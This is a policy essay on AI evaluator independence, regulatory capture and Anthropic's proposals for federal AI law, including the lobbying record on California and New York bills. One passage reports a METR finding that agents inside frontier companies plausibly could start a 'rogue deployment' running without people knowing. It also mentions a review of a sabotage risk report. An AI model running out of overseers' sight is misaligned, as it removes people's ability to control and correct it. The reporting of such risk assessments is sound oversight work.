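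There is good evidence from pollution auditing that how auditors are hired, paid and checked affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally hired and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was actually over the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the central pool alone may not explain the results. Rechecking a factory's emissions is also much easier than rechecking an evaluation of an AI model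 that only its developer can run.

Government institutes don't depend on fees or donors. Taxpayers fund UK AISI, and its staff's pay doesn't depend on Anthropic's share price. But it still relies largely on companies' goodwill to test models before release, and a government that wants investment from AI companies has a conflict of interest when it tests their products. In February 2025, the British government announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services, on the same day it changed the institute's name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute. The US government removed "safety" from its own institute's name a few months later. A new minister can also change what UK AISI studies.

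Bank supervision suggests that legally requiring AI companies to pay their evaluators and give them access would make the largest difference. Like the rating agencies, the main supervisor of American national banks is funded by fees from the companies it assesses, but the law obliges banks to pay, and a bank can't withhold the fee or lock out an examiner because it disliked a report. Even under this system, some lenders have been able to switch regulators. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status to move to a different federal regulator with a more relaxed reputation. An AI law that let companies pick from a list of approved evaluators would invite the same behaviour.

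### Whether METR's findings are lenient

METR's handling of an Anthropic risk report suggests that it does not go easy on the company. In the report, published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR reviewed that argument with access to some non-public material and found, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes to the public version, and METR wrote an updated review to reflect them. METR (2026) then published both reviews and recommended that readers use the original, which judged the report as Anthropic had first written it. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would more likely have recommended the updated review.

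METR was milder about a separate Anthropic report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the people using it. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR may have been lenient, or the report may have been better. Someone without ties to Anthropic would need to read the same unredacted version to find out.

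METR's largest assessment covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people knowing. METR needs the four companies' cooperation, so its willingness to publish this finding is some evidence of independence. It is weaker evidence against Bass, who claims that METR and Anthropic both profit from alarm. He could read a mild review as METR protecting Anthropic and a frightening one as METR spreading fear, so counting harsh reports can't test his theory.

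The review of the automated research argument is more useful here, because it contradicted Anthropic's claim to be safe without making the model seem more powerful. One such case makes crude favouritism unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a subtler bias, such as treating Anthropic more leniently than OpenAI on the same evidence. Researchers could test for that by removing company names from the companies' safety reports and having METR and an evaluator with different donors grade them separately.

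A biased evaluator could also leave things out, and readers would have trouble noticing. In the four-company assessment, the companies had no editorial control but approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, according to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's announcement. METR has acknowledged that it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust in an earlier review of one of the company's reports. The embedded team can check more of those answers itself while its access lasts.

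## When safety rules favour the companies that ask for them

Dario Amodei has asked Congress for a federal law that would give evaluators access no company can withdraw. He also wants mandatory tests, a waiting period before a new model may be used to help build its successor, and an agency with the power to block training. Critics reply that his company, Anthropic, can afford all this more easily than its rivals can. Economists have long been suspicious of companies that ask for regulation, though most of their evidence comes from other industries.

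### Why an industry might want rules

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This contradicted the usual view at the time, that governments regulate industries to protect the public from them. Politicians need votes and money, which an industry can supply. In return, the state can give the industry subsidies, limit new competitors, act against substitute products or fix prices. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk carriers since 1938.

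He also tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. Railways lost freight to heavy trucks and wanted low limits, while farmers used trucks and wanted high ones. States tended to set higher limits where farmers were stronger and lower limits where railways were stronger.

Stigler's theory explains some laws much better than others. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 although most of the large carriers objected, and many companies have fought pollution rules that later became law. His claim is best treated as a tendency and checked against each bill.

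Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added the role of people who want a rule for moral reasons, which Stigler had mostly left out. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) takes its name from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support such a law because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because it closes the legal shops for a day. A politician can take money from the bootleggers and defend the law with the Baptists' arguments. The two groups never have to meet, and the Baptists may be sincere and even right about alcohol.

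Groups that support the same law for different reasons can want different details in it. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, nearly all new coal-fired power stations had to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, however clean their coal was. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air. Mining interests in the eastern states wanted to stop power stations from switching to low-sulphur coal from the West, even though switching would often have been a cheaper way to cut pollution. Both groups got a law, but the scrubber requirement favoured the eastern mines because it gave power stations less reason to switch.

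The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's model to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists are the people who fear AI, and the bootleggers are the executives who would earn more if regulation kept out competitors. The model fits AI awkwardly in one respect, because the founder of a frontier developer can be both.

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues more specifically that the usual reasons for regulating AI are also reasons to expect capture. If the technology is very powerful, companies have a strong incentive to lobby for control over who may build it. If it is hard to understand, legislators have to rely on the companies' experts. If it changes quickly, Congress will probably leave the details to an agency, where the public pays less attention. A captured regulator would also do more damage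 than usual, because it would help a few companies keep control of an unusually powerful technology.

Metcalf's argument is a good reason to write AI rules carefully but a weaker reason to have none, because the features that make capture more likely also make an accident more harmful. Anyone who fully accepts the argument still has to compare the harm from a captured regulator with the harm from having no regulator.

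### What a fixed cost does to small companies

A safety rule can favour large companies simply by costing every company the same amount. Suppose a law requires each developer to pay for a $10 million audit every year (the figures here are invented). A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it on the audit, while one with $100 million would spend 10%, which could easily be its whole profit.

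Most of the recent bills exempt small developers. Illinois's SB 315, for example, sets its threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. The table applies that threshold to the invented audit.

| Annual revenue | Audit cost with no exemption | Audit cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | 0 |
| $499 million | 2% | 0 |
| $501 million | 2% | 2% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
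| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The exemption spares start-ups, so the usual argument that large companies use such rules to crush them no longer holds. The burden is now heaviest for a company just above the $500 million threshold, which pays a hundred times as large a share of its revenue as the largest company does. Such a company is the most likely to challenge the leaders within a few years. A company nearing the threshold also has a reason to stay below it for a while, or to sell itself to a larger company that already has auditors.

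A revenue threshold would also miss a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing yet. Anthropic tried to deal with this in a framework for federal legislation published in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework covers a developer only if it trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations in training, and either has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research.

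David Sacks, the venture capitalist who questioned METR's independence in September, has made a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP his main evidence of regulatory capture. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports that he published details of a bill that Anthropic's lobbyists were promoting in Congress. Today's leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, so the threshold is about a hundred times too low to single them out. California and New York both chose 10²⁶, according to a passage reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Sacks added that a start-up adapting an open-weight model of that size would "presumably" be subject to all the rules.

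Amodei has denied trying to burden small firms, and wrote that the rules Anthropic supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". He and Sacks can both be right about the compute threshold and still disagree about its effect, which depends on whether the bill includes the June framework's financial tests. If it does, a start-up that adapts somebody else's model is exempt, and the low threshold matters only for companies that are already large. If the lobbyists left those tests out, Sacks has a strong case. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the draft.

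### What the two essays ask for

Besides embedded evaluators, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed coordination among companies and governments in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Pacing meant giving companies enough time to make models safe while training and technical progress continue. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The phrase is meant to reassure American companies that they can slow down safely, but it will also interest anyone who suspects regulatory capture, because a leader who slows down along with everyone else keeps the lead.

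The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. It proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing itself. Under the proposal, as Hot Air describes it, companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or selling it. They would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without adequate safeguards.

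InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that in the essay Amodei also proposes stopping shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cutting off Chinese customers' remote access to data centres and acting more firmly against distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

The table shows who would probably pay for each proposal and who would gain. The entries are inferences from how the companies earn money, and the text of an actual bill could change any of them.

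| Proposal | Who would bear the cost | Who would gain | Effect on makers of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, tests and audits | Developers that test least today; customers who wait longer for a release | Evaluators; companies that already test heavily; the public, if tests catch real dangers | They must find problems before publishing, because they cannot recall a model |
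| Embedded evaluators | Companies that have not yet let any in | Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised to | Smaller effect on secrecy, since outsiders can already study the weights |
| Antitrust permission to agree on pace | Customers, chip makers and companies that hoped to catch up | Companies inside the agreement | Gain if they stay outside it; lose if it binds them |
| Waiting period for self-improvement | The company with the best model and the most automated research | Companies just behind it | Hard to obey, because anyone can put published weights to work at once |
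| Blocking above capability thresholds | Whoever reaches a threshold first without adequate safeguards | Companies that have already paid for strong security | Could amount to a ban on publishing the most capable models |
| Chip controls and measures against distillation | Nvidia, Chinese developers and American users of cheap Chinese models | American developers that keep their weights private | Chinese makers lose chips and training material; American ones lose rivals |

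Mandatory tests and audits come closest to what economists call raising rivals' costs. A company that already runs them loses little when the law requires them, while others have to start from nothing. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the major developers already test their models before release. The extra cost would therefore fall mainly on less careful companies. A safety campaigner would want that outcome too, so knowing who bears the cost isn't enough to tell a good rule from a captured one.

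The waiting period is harder to explain as a favour to Anthropic. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports a recent METR estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly with help from AI. A ban on using new models for research most hurts the companies that rely on them most for that work. It would also tend to help companies that are behind, because a company whose new model only matches the best existing one might not have to wait at all.

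Critics have attributed Anthropic's proposal both to its lead and to the prospect of losing that lead. OhmyNews found the timing suspicious because Google had just released its Gemini 4 models, which some reviewers ranked above Claude. But when Amodei first called for pacing in September, Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Either could be a motive, but an explanation that fits any position Anthropic is in is little help in judging the proposal.

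Even so, Gemini is a serious competitor, and the 60 to 90 days would apply to Google too. Anthropic has so far imposed only 14 days on itself, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so it is asking for a law that requires a wait at least four times as long. It may fear losing ground if it waits longer alone, or it may expect the law to hurt its rivals more. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that the 14-day rule exempts work on safety and security, and that Anthropic decides which work counts.

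Open-weight developers have more reason to fear the blocking power than any other proposal. The tests Amodei describes include attempts to breach the security around a company's model weights. If an agency required strong protection against theft for training above a certain threshold, a company that planned to publish its weights could not comply. Amodei would probably answer that a model dangerous enough to need such protection should not be published. Even if he is right, the rule would reduce the competition that Anthropic's closed models face from free ones.

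Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, asked Amodei to prove his sincerity by supporting a law that would hurt Anthropic. The law would require companies to release the weights of any model they offer to the public, so they would have less to gain by racing. Gold builds AI infrastructure and might benefit from such a law. His test doesn't work, because Amodei has a safety reason to refuse as well as a commercial one, since users can remove the safeguards from a model once its weights are public.

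The measures against China may be worth the most to Anthropic, although most critics focus on audits. Hot Air describes Chinese open-weight models that are up to 30 times cheaper to run than American ones, and cites an index on which one of them scored 0.6 points below OpenAI's best model. A law that slowed these competitors would protect the prices of every closed American developer. It would also serve a national-security purpose that many politicians accept without persuasion from Anthropic.

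Investors' reactions can sometimes show who expects to gain from a rule. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay, even though Amodei had announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. The rise is weak evidence that investors saw no threat in his proposals. Tech Trenches notes that MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy them. Anthropic's prospectus had also disclosed a training delay in October, so the delay was not entirely news.

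### When rivals agree to slow down

Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Sherman Act of 1890 bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies are usually allowed to develop common safety standards, but an agreement on how fast to improve their products is much closer to what the law forbids.

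The US government has treated such an agreement as illegal before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American carmakers for conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced smog. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a shared public problem. They settled without admitting they had broken the law.

Safety motives are also a poor defence for agreements that restrict competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is unsafe and that anyone who wants an exception should ask Congress. By that reasoning, AI companies may lobby together for a legal limit on how fast they develop AI, but they take a serious legal risk if they agree on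 one privately.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the result would be a cartel in either case. In an ordinary cartel, companies produce less to raise prices. AI companies that agreed to slow down would spend less on training, and their existing models would stay near the frontier for longer and earn more.

Stigler showed in an earlier paper on oligopoly that cartels tend to fail because members cheat in secret. Amodei's embedded evaluators could remove this obstacle to collusion, since he describes them as the key to verifying any commitment on pace. An inspector who can prove that a rival is not secretly training a dangerous model can also prove that it is not secretly competing. No safety agreement can work without some such check, so any agreement that works could also help companies collude.

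Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to pace development, in a passage that The American Conservative quotes. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants companies to begin setting standards voluntarily, because laws take time. The voluntary standards deserve more suspicion. If an agency sets a limit, it has to publish the rule, a court can strike it down, and someone other than the companies decides when it ends. A limit that companies negotiate among themselves has none of these protections unless Congress requires them as a condition of allowing the negotiation.

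### What the companies did about actual bills

Companies risk little by saying that they welcome regulation. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the most capable models should need a licence and that the rules should not burden small companies. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the EU's AI Act. Companies' responses to bills that legislators might pass are therefore better evidence for judging the accusation of regulatory capture.

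California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and pay for yearly audits. The state could have sued a developer whose failures led to a disaster. Under a simple version of Stigler's theory, the largest companies should have welcomed the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government, and Meta said the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models.

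Anthropic at first asked for major changes to the bill. It wanted the state to act mainly after a company had caused harm, and it opposed creating a new agency. Legislators accepted much of this, and Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed it, partly because it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous, so the exemption meant to be fair to small developers helped defeat the bill.

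Its successor, SB 53, required much less. It mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they met certain federal or European commitments, which would have spared it separate state duties. Meta called the law a positive step after it passed. Google gave it no comparable endorsement.

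New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. In June 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticised the bill as too broad and warned that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Alex Bores, its sponsor in the state assembly, replied that the bill did not apply to those companies. The AI Alliance, an industry group that includes Meta, opposed it. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's law and signed it in December. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. Anthropic later backed Illinois's SB 315, according to The Decoder.

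On paper, California's SB 813 was the bill most open to capture. The state would have licensed private bodies to certify AI developers, and a certified developer would have gained some protection in court if its model injured someone. Companies would have had a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, as mortgage lenders once looked for the most lenient regulator. The four companies were much less vocal about this bill than about SB 1047, and it stalled in 2025.

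These cases don't support the claim that the leading companies have used safety rules to shut out small ones. Every successful bill spared small developers, and most of the leading companies fought the only strict bill. The record better fits what Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), call corrosive capture, in which an industry uses its influence to weaken regulation. Companies opposed expensive duties, accepted cheap ones and then took credit for supporting regulation.

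Regulatory capture is hard to prove. Carpenter asks anyone alleging it to say what the public interest required, to show that policy moved away from that and towards the industry's interest, and to show that the industry intended this. The lobbying against SB 1047 meets the last condition. Whether the veto harmed the public depends on how good the bill was, and informed people with no financial stake disagreed about that.

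Anthropic has also begun to ask for stricter rules. It had supported transparency laws, but Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, and the framework released with it call for mandatory tests and a power to block models. In the second pacing essay, Amodei wrote that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should remain free in most areas to go further than Congress. An incumbent that only wanted to keep out competitors would normally ask for the opposite, a single national rule and protection from lawsuits. Anthropic has given up little by taking these positions so far, because Congress has passed nothing. Its lobbying on the final text of a bill will be better evidence of its motives.

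Anthropic's record under SB 53 is already less flattering. thezvi notes that the company wrote a compliance framework for the law separate from its own safety policy, and takes this as a sign that it will prepare one document for the regulator and another "for real". A company may have innocent reasons to keep its legal commitments separate from its goals. Still, when a law lets developers write their own standards, they will tend to write ones they can easily meet.

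### What the accusers stand to gain

Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and in August 2026 compared the proposed regulator to a driving-licence office where models would queue for approval. He was the White House's AI adviser when he made the first remark. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that he had kept stakes in hundreds of companies with links to AI. Sacks disputed the article, and his office said he had followed the ethics rules. Many of those companies would gain from light regulation, as would Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded.

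Andreessen Horowitz, the firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, campaigned against SB 1047 in the name of small companies, which it calls "Little Tech". It invests in many of them, including developers of open-weight models. But it also speaks for some very large companies, since it has backed Elon Musk's xAI, a frontier developer, and Andreessen has long sat on the board of Meta.

Meta has released many open-weight models and would lose from any rule that made publication harder. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, and would lose Chinese customers under the export controls that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2025 that Amodei thought AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic said Amodei had never claimed this. Nvidia also agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main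 site for sharing open-weight models.

Foreign governments also have interests in this debate. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accusing Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies" to exclude China. Sacks makes a similar complaint, but he argues against the same proposals by warning that China will win.

Stigler's theory applies to these groups as much as to Anthropic, because an industry that persuades the state to leave it alone has also obtained a policy for its own benefit. A venture capital firm that defeats a bill by talking about start-ups acts much like the bootlegger who quotes the Baptist, except that it appeals to innovation instead of temperance.

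The accusers' interests don't make the accusation false, and some people make it without an obvious financial stake. Karpf, for instance, accepts that Amodei may be sincere and that competition is pushing AI companies towards bad decisions, but asks why anyone should let the industry police itself. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* argues against broad limits on using AI to improve AI, and discloses that its author works at OpenAI, which a strict speed limit would slow down. But it also supports laws to keep humans in control of the process, so its author doesn't oppose every rule that would cost his employer money.

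### How to write a law that is harder to capture

Legislators can start by changing the threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models as entities, because a compute threshold can quickly go out of date. This would also spare a start-up that adapts an existing model. To avoid a sudden jump in cost at $500 million in revenue, a law could charge each covered developer a fee in proportion to its revenue and use the money to pay for the audits. At 0.02%, a company with $501 million in revenue would pay about $100,000 instead of the invented figure of $10 million, and the largest company would pay the same as before.

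Who does the testing matters about as much. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in its review of a proposed federal framework, notes that because there are roughly five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. If private evaluators do the work, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would bar those that an AI company owns, that have other significant business with it, or whose pay depends on their findings. These conditions could exclude some large firms. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and will pay it $1 billion over five years. If much of that money is for other services, Accenture would fail the condition on other business.

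In the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, a developer may release its model if the government misses the testing deadline. This answers Sacks's worry about a queue and stops a slow agency from holding back a newcomer. But it gives companies a reason to lobby for a small testing budget, since an understaffed agency would let most models through. A law could keep the deadline and use fees from the companies to guarantee the budget.

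Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, the French co-founder of an AI video start-up, responded to the second essay by objecting that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam has a stake in the rules, but he is right that interested parties would have reason to seek control of a power to block models. Legislators can limit that power by requiring the agency to publish its thresholds in advance, give written reasons for its decisions and allow appeals in court. Models with the same capability, including those already on sale, should carry the same duties whether they come from an established company or a newcomer.

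In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a useful test for any new measure. The measure should not systematically disadvantage more cautious developers or create an apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Permission for companies to coordinate would fail this test unless it were narrow. Congress could limit it to named safety measures, forbid any discussion of prices or customers, make the agreements public and let the permission expire after a year or two.

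None of this helps much if only the companies turn up when the agency writes its detailed rules. In 1991, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a remedy they called tripartism. The law would give a public-interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with the industry and the right to go to court if the regulator failed to act. An industry would have to win over two bodies instead of one. To stop companies choosing a friendly group, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted several groups to compete for the seat. For AI, legislators could reserve one seat for people worried about catastrophe and another for those who work on present harms, and make sure neither group depends on a donor with shares in a frontier developer.

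## How voluntary measures and calls for more evidence can hold off law

Companies can make a rule seem unnecessary or premature before anyone starts to write it, while public-interest groups can join negotiations only after the writing has begun. Companies can design a product so that an existing law doesn't apply to it, adopt safeguards before anyone requires them, ask for more evidence, or warn that regulation would hand the lead to China. Any of these may also be good for the public, so outsiders can rarely tell a company's intent from the act alone.

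### Safeguards that also keep the law away

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, build on an idea that the law professor Tim Wu developed in 2003 to explain file-sharing networks such as Napster. Suppose breaking a law carries a $100 million fine and regulators have a one-in-ten chance of detecting the breach. The expected cost is $10 million, which a company can lower through avoidance or change. Avoidance means making detection less likely, or changing what the company does so that the law's definitions no longer cover it. Change means getting the law softened or influencing a future one. Wu thought of change mainly as lobbying, but Yew and Judge argue that AI companies now use technology for both avoidance and change.

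Their examples of avoidance include synthetic data, which is generated by a computer rather than collected from real people. Suppose a company wants to train an image model but would need licences for millions of photographs. It can instead train on pictures generated by another model that learned from such photographs. The US Copyright Office protects only works with a human author, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2025, so the company can argue that nobody owns the generated pictures. A company that generates medical records can argue that privacy law doesn't apply because the records describe no real patient. Adobe promoted its Firefly image generator as designed not to infringe copyright, though some of Firefly's training pictures came from Midjourney, a model that had learned from real images.

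A court might reject these arguments, and a generated picture that closely copies a photograph can still infringe the photographer's rights. Synthetic records may also protect patients better than real ones. Yew and Judge argue that legislators who hear only about how such techniques protect people may overlook their effect on the law, not that the techniques fail to protect people.

As an example of change, Yew and Judge look at how companies test models for dangerous abilities. Several frontier developers have made voluntary if-then commitments to apply certain safeguards if tests show that a model can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both work this way. Companies describe the tests as rigorous, which makes their promises look sufficient, but they also describe the science of testing as young,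 which makes a detailed law look premature. In a 2024 letter on California's SB 1047, Dario Amodei called the youth of this science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments and companies then pay for more research, which makes both the tests and the voluntary promises more credible. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters light a controlled fire to stop a larger one.

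A company can honestly rely on its tests and still oppose writing them into a statute, because a test can be good enough to reveal a danger but too crude to rule one out. The bigger weakness of a voluntary commitment is that the company can rewrite it by itself, which it could not do with a legal duty. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

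Voluntary measures can also make a law easier to pass. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and legislators could point out that the leading companies already had one. Yew and Judge's idea of change covers both promises that lead to a law and promises that replace one, so we can't use it to identify which promises cause delay. Both are affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety research group at Berkeley, so their criticism comes from inside the field.

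### When a demand for evidence becomes a delay

Stephen Casper, the MIT researcher who suggested the term "backburning" to Yew and Judge, has a related concern about calls for evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that good policy needs evidence, but argue that legislators who demand strong evidence before acting will neglect some dangers and may make that evidence harder to gather.

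Calls for more evidence can delay law partly because companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened users after its release in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also warn companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opponent may use the documents in court. For some accidents, there is no evidence until it is too late. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

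Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation. They print three unsigned quotations and invite readers to guess the speakers, who are a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a physicist arguing against action on climate change in 1990, and a group of members of Congress opposing SB 1047 in 2024. The quotations sound alike, but this proves little about AI, because people who were right to wait would have used much the same words.

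Casper and colleagues' solution distinguishes substantive rules from process rules. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with AI, much as a ban on an ingredient limits a food company. A process rule limits how they do it, usually by requiring them to record or disclose something, much as food companies must print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that uncertainty can justify postponing a substantive rule, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures, including a register of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

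Casper and colleagues are most critical of *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors. It argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta. Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded companies that AI regulation might affect, such as World Labs, Together.ai and Databricks. In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't name the companies.

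The article should have named these jobs and start-ups, since a legislator could easily have taken it for the view of 17 academics with no stake in the matter. The omission is weaker evidence that anyone wanted to delay regulation, because the ties were public knowledge and Casper and colleagues identified none for the other 12 authors. The article itself also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though it gave regulators no particular role in them.

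The authors do not seem to have answered the criticism of their disclosures in print. In 2025 all 17 of them, with three new co-authors, published *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* in *Science*. They argued that policy should also speed up the production of evidence, which is close to what Casper and colleagues wanted. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) has since proposed that conference as the place for experts to reach agreement, and he declares the Stanford fellowship that funded him. But companies would have some influence on a consensus formed there, since Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the conference in 2023.

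There is also a serious case for waiting. Legislators seldom repeal a bad law quickly, and a rule aimed at the wrong danger can use up the political attention that the right one needed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't act on estimates of catastrophic risk, because there is no past data to check them against. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wants new rules only once people understand what AI adds to the risks of existing computer systems. His firm would gain from the delay, but his point is fair, because restricting a chatbot achieves little if a search engine already gives people the same dangerous instructions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a central regulator could come under pressure not only from the AI industry but also from lawyers, universities,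 media companies and others whose income AI threatens, who might use it to protect themselves from competition.

How much evidence a rule needs depends on what it costs and how much damage it could prevent. If a rule costs C and would prevent a loss of L from a danger that has a probability p of being real, it is worth adopting when p × L is greater than C. Suppose a restriction on training costs $10 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage. It is worthwhile only if the danger is more than 20% likely. If a reporting rule costs $100 million and would prevent $5 billion of damage by giving earlier warning, it is worthwhile above 2%. Process rules such as this one can therefore be justified on weaker evidence. The formula is much less help with human extinction, because L is so large that even a tiny p would justify very costly rules, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can estimate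 p.

Casper and colleagues take the cost of process rules a little too lightly. They reply that the leading developers have already promised to do the most burdensome things on their list, but that doesn't help a smaller competitor, for which an independent assessment can be a heavy fixed cost.

### What companies tell policymakers

Companies make many of their arguments in private, so Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed people who follow AI policy closely. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and think-tank experts, most of them in the United States. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

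| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Taking part directly in policymaking, for example by lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing the researchers whom policymakers consult | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling which information reaches policymakers | 9 |
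| Status | Benefiting from policymakers' respect for prestigious companies | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing the journalists whom policymakers read | 7 |

These numbers show how many experts considered a channel important, not how well it works. The list may have prompted some answers, and someone from an AI company might have described the same meetings differently. Still, the interviewees were not simply hostile to industry, since most did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Most were also more worried about weak or absent rules than about strict rules that protect established companies.

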